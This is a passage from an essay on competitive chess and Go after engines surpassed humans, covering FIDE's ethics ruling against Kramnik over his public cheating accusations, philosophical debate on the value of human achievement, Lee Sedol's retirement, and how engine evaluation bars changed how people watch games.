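FIDE's management board filed a complaint against Kramnik that November, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December, asking for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. Kramnik replied that he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, but had accused nobody. He called "Cheating Tuesdays" a joke about the event as a whole. He said that other players had insulted him first and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate. He argued that the experts had misrepresented his method, which looks for results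 above expectation rather than winning streaks, and he accused Regan of bias.

On 3 July 2026, a three-member panel of the ethics commission unanimously found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. Two members also found that he had made unjustified and reckless accusations of cheating, reasoning that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even if no one states it directly. The panel dismissed three other charges, including one of causing reputational harm.

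The panel did not decide whether Kramnik's method works. It said the experts could not definitively show the method to be unreliable because he had not fully disclosed it. FIDE said in its summary that the findings concerned how he had made the allegations public and how they had affected others. The majority held that even if his analysis had justified a private inquiry, it did not justify naming players in public.

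The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed with the majority on the accusation charges. He compared Kramnik's posts with Carlsen's withdrawal and argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. He also thought there were acceptable grounds for suspicion, citing public comments by other leading players, including Caruana, who had written that he did not respect Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating.

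The panel banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended if he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. It also ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. Kramnik appealed within days, alleging repeated procedural violations, Aleshin reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). The Court of Arbitration for Sport scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September, Kramnik's lawyers also filed a civil suit in Lausanne seeking $675,000 from FIDE, INFOX.ru reported in *Крамник потребовал от FIDE 675 тысяч долларов* (2026).

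### What suspicion costs honest players

An honest player has no good way to disprove an accusation. A low z-score is evidence against heavy assistance, but it cannot rule out a single hint, which nobody can reliably detect. The better the result, the less convincing an innocent explanation sounds. Shortly before his death, Naroditsky said that when he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025).

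Navara told FIDE that the accusations gave him panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and trouble sleeping and concentrating, and that his rating quickly fell by 68 points. A drop of that size means an expected score of about 40% against former equals. Kramnik says that he never accused Navara of cheating and promptly clarified a post Navara had misunderstood.

Young players are especially exposed to false suspicion, because a child who has just become much stronger can appear to be cheating with a phone to anyone who compares the results with an old rating. The Fair Play Commission said that Kramnik's targets included children as young as ten.

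Undetected cheating also deprives honest players of prize money and rating points, so discouraging complaints would not solve the problem. FIDE has players report their suspicions confidentially. The ethics panel noted that the people who run established detection systems, including Regan, do not publish figures on named individuals. Confidentiality protects a player while investigators check the evidence, but it leaves other competitors unsure whether anyone is investigating. Stricter monitoring can reassure them about future events, but it cannot show whether a player cheated in past games.

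## What a human result means when machines are stronger

Until about 2005, the world chess champion could claim to be the best human player, the best player of any kind and the best judge of a difficult position. Many people also took the title as proof of an outstanding mind. Nobody had much reason to separate these claims until engines made some of them false.

### Four claims behind a title

Tournaments and ratings compare people with one another under the same limits, so the existence of stronger engines doesn't change the results unless a player secretly uses one. The world championship title has become a poorer guide to who is the best human player, but only because Magnus Carlsen, who leads the rating list, no longer competes for it.

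The second claim is now false, and the third mostly no longer holds. The German master Siegbert Tarrasch placed chess "on the borderline between game, art and science", and leading players did much of the science by testing rival principles in their games. Anicker, who studied 271 hours of broadcast commentary from 2013 to 2024, argues that engines are now the only authority on how good a move is. Commentators who liked a move that the engine did not rate highly would call it good "practically speaking". During the 2024 championship match, a former title challenger said that ten years earlier a grandmaster with a laptop could have faced a supercomputer without fear, but suspected that a supercomputer might now do better without a grandmaster's help.

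Engines can be wrong despite their authority, because they only estimate the value of most positions. A new version may reverse an old one's evaluation. But a player who disagrees with the engine is usually wrong, and one who is right generally needs another engine to prove it.

It is harder to judge the claim, made by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw in 1958, that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue showed that a machine can play superbly and do nothing else. That tells us little about people, who cannot search at a machine's speed and have to rely on memory, judgement and hours of concentration. A human title is still good evidence of those abilities, though it never showed how well a champion would do at anything else.

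### Sprinters and fighter jets

Those who think little has been lost can appeal to the philosopher Bernard Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Marginalian (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits distinguishes a game's prelusory goal from its lusory goal. The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as being past a finishing line. The lusory goal is winning, which makes sense only within the rules. A runner who drives to the line reaches the first goal but does not win the race. Choosing a slower method for no reason would be irrational at work, but in a game the slower method is essential.

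On this view, an engine is like the car. A player who secretly plays its moves may deliver checkmate but has not won a game of chess. A more efficient way of producing good moves therefore does not change what honest players are trying to do.

In *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, Karlan (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of achievement. He starts from the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, in which an achievement is a difficult process that leads to an outcome through the person's own competence, so climbing Everest counts but taking a helicopter to the summit does not. Karlan sees no reason why the existence of fighter jets should make it less of an achievement to be the world's fastest sprinter.

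He also argues that rank adds little value of its own. If the universe contained only five Go players, all untalented, being the best of them would be worth almost nothing. If two superb rivals played a long series and one always won narrowly, most of the value would lie in the games themselves. He argues too that a program such as AlphaGo does not belong in the ranking, because playing well is not difficult for it and it does not act for reasons.

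Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, disputes the second argument. Kieval reads Bradford as implying that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement and that the credit belongs to the system itself. If that is right, a machine can outrank people as an achiever, which weakens the comparison with a jet, though the first argument would still hold.

Karlan finds two sources of value in high-level play: the game records, which others study for their beauty and strategy, and the player's exercise of human abilities. Engines now produce stronger games to study. According to Anicker, the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer considers old human games too inaccurate to matter for current practice. In Edmonds (2018), *Escaping checkmate*, the grandmaster and commentator Danny King says younger players see chess history as irrelevant to learning the game. The argument that little is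 lost therefore has to rest mainly on the player's exercise of human abilities.

One could also object that thinking is different from running, because people always knew that horses were faster, but reasoning seemed unique to humans. Karlan replies that developing an ability can be worthwhile even if others have it too. Learning to reason would be no less valuable if we discovered aliens who could reason as well as people. This is a good defense of the value of developing an ability, but it may not console people who took pride in belonging to the only species that could play chess well.

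### Does help from engines make success too easy?

Bradford holds that difficulty gives an achievement much of its value. If two novelists write equally good books but one overcomes great hardship to do it, that novelist's book is the greater achievement. On this view, engines might devalue chess by making good moves easier to find. Karlan discusses a version of this worry from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who argue that automation leaves many workers maintaining machines and following instructions, with fewer chances to achieve anything.

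Karlan replies that most human skills are far from their limit, so people with better training attempt harder things. Competitive chess is further protected because opponents set the difficulty. If everyone improves equally with the same engines, winning is as hard as before. The worry applies more to solving chess problems alone, where an engine can make the task trivial and no opponent makes it harder again.

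Difficulty is not always valuable either. Karlan borrows an example from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji about a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, both gifted poets. The brother has every opportunity and writes great poems, while the sister has to fit her writing around housework and writes worse ones. It would be odd to say that her extra difficulty made up for what her society denied her. Engines removed some obstacles of this kind. A talented child far from any strong club used to face more difficulty than one in Moscow, and usually achieved less.

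Karlan also fears that AI will mainly help people who already have the money to train. The strongest chess engine is free, however, and in the Cold War comparison described earlier, chess computers helped weaker players most. But in a lecture reported in Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the gap in Go between the top players and the rest, because the best players make better use of it. Both could be right, since early chess computers mainly gave isolated players an opponent to practise against, while learning from a far stronger program takes skill.

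### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee was one of the world's best Go players when he lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. "I'm not at the top, even if I become the number one," he told the Yonhap news agency, as CNN (2019) reported. He also had other reasons. Futurism's *Even if I become the number one* adds that he had already left South Korea's professional league over its handling of money, and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan.

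His later explanations go further. In 2020 he said on television that he had learned Go as scholarship and art, and that AI had made him question whether it was really so valuable. Kim's *Lee Sedol* reports that he would not choose to become a professional again. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he said in 2024 he had stopped enjoying his games. He gave his fullest account in an August 2026 interview with Yeon (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생*. He said he had hoped to develop the game, show others a way forward and inspire them, but being a professional lost its meaning when he had to understand and follow AI instead.

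Karlan's comparison with a jet answers the reason Lee gave in 2019 but not the one he gave in 2026. Sprinters do not expect to make discoveries about running that a jet would make redundant. Lee had expected to add to what people knew about Go, so he lost that role as well as his rank.

Lee Se-dol often compares studying with AI to looking at an answer sheet. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he describes the Go he grew up with as an art in which two people think alone, then meet to create a single masterpiece. In his memoir, he asks what a professional is for in "a game with a predetermined answer", according to The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. The rules of Go and chess have always determined which moves are best, and programs still only estimate them. But players can now look up a better answer than their own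 before they have struggled with the question.

Lee's reaction to his one win against AlphaGo shows how much he cared about the way he played. The Blue Roof reports that he won the fourth game with a move meant to make the program miscalculate, which he would not have tried against a person. He felt that he had cheated, so he played normally in the fifth game and lost.

He also sees benefits. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, on the website of AlphaGo's owner, Google, that players around the world had used the program to look for new moves and strategies. He told Yeon that he would accept the match again and considered it an honour to have been the first. At a conference in September 2026, he said Go had shown that people improve faster the more they study AI (Jang, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화…*). He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, to that between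 heaven and earth.

Go programs may not be quite as strong as Lee Sedol suggested when he said nobody could defeat them. Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년…* that Shin lost the first of three games to the program KataGo on 17 July 2026. But PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a person has now won a series. How closely that result reflects relative strength depends on whether the program gave a handicap.

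### Discovery and originality

Chess players have lost something similar to what Lee describes. The New Atlantis explains that engines reduced the number of unclear positions, in which both players believed they had a chance. It argues that chess became better understood but less mysterious and creative. Burke (2026) writes in *What if Everything Goes Right?* that professional chess is in many ways "the art of most skillfully imitating a machine".

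This describes the memorised opening better than the rest of the game. During the 2024 title match, a commentator said players often don't understand their own preparation because the computer is "far, far too strong for you". Many players therefore leave the engine's preferred lines early. Anicker thinks this is the most likely reason top players' measured accuracy has recently fallen, while Bilalić and colleagues suggest faster games and the pandemic. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but if Anicker is right, some of the apparent decline reflects independent play.

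The journalist Francisco Toro took a more optimistic view in the online magazine Persuasion in 2023. He argued that engines had expanded human mastery, and that today's best players are "human-machine hybrids" whom no grandmaster from before computers could match. The second claim is too strong, since Fischer came third in Alliot's simulated matches between champions. A reader objected to the word "hybrid" because using a tool, such as a car, does not make a person part machine. The objection is fair for tournament chess, where players have to find or remember every move without help.

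Players can still discover ideas for themselves, but engines have taken over much of the work of finding ideas that nobody has found before. Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero in 2019 as a "knowledge revolution", and chess probably gains more new ideas now than it did before, but people supply a smaller share of them. Professional Go players have used AI to revise centuries-old opening patterns, but they now rely on a narrower range of patterns than before, especially at the top.

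Judit Polgár and Ernő Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, are concerned with the second kind of discovery. According to ChessBase's summary, their joint essay *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026) argues that people risk losing the experience of thinking, experimenting, failing and discovering. Tournament chess protects this experience by banning help during the game, so players still get hours of it in every round. A student at home can get the answer in a second and has to decide to think first. The risk is therefore greater in learning chess than in competing at it.

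### The evaluation bar

Engines have also changed how people watch games. Broadcasts show the engine's evaluation as a bar beside the board, which indicates who is better and by how much. The bar stays near the middle when the position is level and jumps when a player makes a serious mistake, so spectators often know at once that a player has a lost position, before either player realizes it.

According to Anicker, the commentators at the 2013 title match worked without engines and told viewers they were offering a human perspective, but anyone at home with an engine could see when they were wrong. If the broadcast had shown the engine's best move, viewers would just have waited to see whether the player found it. From the 2014 match onwards, broadcasters usually displayed the evaluation bar, which shows who is better, but hid the engine's moves. The commentators have to work out why that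 player is better, and they quickly drop an idea when the bar moves against it.

This was a great improvement for most viewers, because they could not otherwise tell who was winning. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer who built a popular site for following Carlsen's games, told The New Atlantis that televised chess in Norway depended on Carlsen and computer analysis. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team told Edmonds that he enjoys anticipating mistakes. Theatre audiences can feel a similar tension when they know of a danger that a character has not noticed.

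The bar can also mislead because the engine assumes best play by both sides. Suppose Black draws with one difficult move, which a grandmaster would find 40% of the time, and loses with any other. The bar shows a level position, although Black's expected score is only 0.2. If Black misses the move, the bar jumps and the choice looks like a blunder, even though most grandmasters would have missed it too. Edmonds describes weak players checking their phones and then mocking grandmasters online for such mistakes.

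The evaluation bar supports both sides of the argument about what human results mean. It makes human mistakes the main attraction, which fits the view that audiences care about people rather than perfect moves. But it also measures every move against an engine, so the players are no longer the final authority on their own games.

### What popularity can settle

Stafford writes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess now than ever before, despite Kasparov's defeat, because an activity's meaning doesn't come from performance alone. Karlan, Edmonds and Anicker also describe chess as thriving. The four offer little evidence. Stafford and Anicker give no figures for the number of players, Karlan cites registrations on the largest chess website in 2020, and Edmonds reports that Chess.com recorded 14 million page views for the 2016 title match.

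The available measures are hard to compare across the period that matters:

- **Rated players.** FIDE lowered the minimum rating for its list in several steps, so the list would have grown even if nobody new had taken up chess.
- **Online membership.** Chess.com had about 29 million active users in January 2026, but the site opened in 2007, after engines had passed people, so it has no earlier figure to compare.
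- **Audiences.** Page views count visits, not people. More than 200 million people watched Lee play AlphaGo, according to Wakabayashi and Young, in *Defeated by A.I., a legend in the board game go warns*, but they were watching a contest between a person and a machine.
- **Prize money.** Anicker reports that Chess.com created events with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE's most important tournaments. These reflect competition between organisers as well as public interest.

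Even a clear rise would have several possible causes. In 2020 the pandemic kept people at home, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a popular drama about a chess prodigy. Engines had been stronger than any person for more than ten years by then, so their dominance cannot explain a sudden jump in that year. Their effect is harder to separate from the effect of streaming, because the engine evaluation bar helped make streamed chess watchable. Comparing chess with other games that people took up during the pandemic would help, but none of these writers makes that comparison.

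The popularity of chess does refute the prediction that people would abandon it once machines played it better. Karlan also takes seriously the possibility that if enough players felt as Lee did, they would give up the game, whatever philosophers said about its value. So far, chess players have not done so in large numbers.

A larger audience for chess does not prove that nothing of value has been lost. Lee did not complain of small audiences, and a larger one would not have given him back the role he wanted. Chess may also have become more popular partly because it changed. Anicker describes shorter games, cameras on players' faces, heart-rate monitors and booths where players talk to viewers during a game. One elite player at the 2024 Candidates tournament said he would not be playing if he could not make videos about his games afterwards. The growth of this kind of chess is consistent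 with both sides of the argument.

### When people want the product

Stafford suggests that other human activities will keep their meaning just as chess has. He points out that people still go to concerts although recordings are everywhere. Anicker is more cautious and distinguishes activities people value for the human participation itself from those they value for the result. Chess spectators want to see someone struggle, and care partly because the players care. A patient having a scan wants the correct diagnosis and would hardly accept a worse one because a person made it.

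Karlan's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out these shapes used to take great skill, and learning to do it could still be an achievement. But universities paid experts to do it because biologists needed the answers. If a program supplies the answers, the skill may survive only as a kind of game, without the salaries that supported it.

Some work in chess was also of this second kind. When Fischer played Boris Spassky for the title in 1972, officials adjourned a game after five hours, and each player's helpers analysed the position before it resumed. Edmonds explains that this practice ended because anyone could now get the best lines from an engine as soon as play stopped. Helpers still prepare openings, but much of their work now consists of running engines. Engines took over much of the analysis because players needed only correct answers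 from it, but they did not replace the players, whom spectators had come to see.

Many occupations mix the two. Readers may want a novel by a particular person, while someone who needs a manual translated may not care who does it. People may also want a human to answer for a result that the human did not produce. One reader of Toro's article reported that his doctor expected doctors to "specialize in taking responsibility". How soon machines take over also depends on how clearly people can measure skill. Anicker notes that nobody can dispute an engine's results in chess, but it is harder to prove that one journalist is better than another, so people in fields like journalism may defend their position for longer.

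Suits thought that people in a utopia where machines did all the necessary work would spend their lives playing games. Philosophers still dispute this thesis (Devine and Lopez Frias 2020, *Notes to Philosophy of Sport*). Burke is not convinced. Writing after OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, he fears that great mathematicians and scientists will end up as entertainers. He argues that people need to feel that others depend on them, and that hobbies cannot meet that need.

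Chess offers little evidence on this point. Champions inspired people and earned a living, but nobody needed their moves the way a patient needs a diagnosis. The game could survive stronger machines partly because it had no practical use for them to take over.
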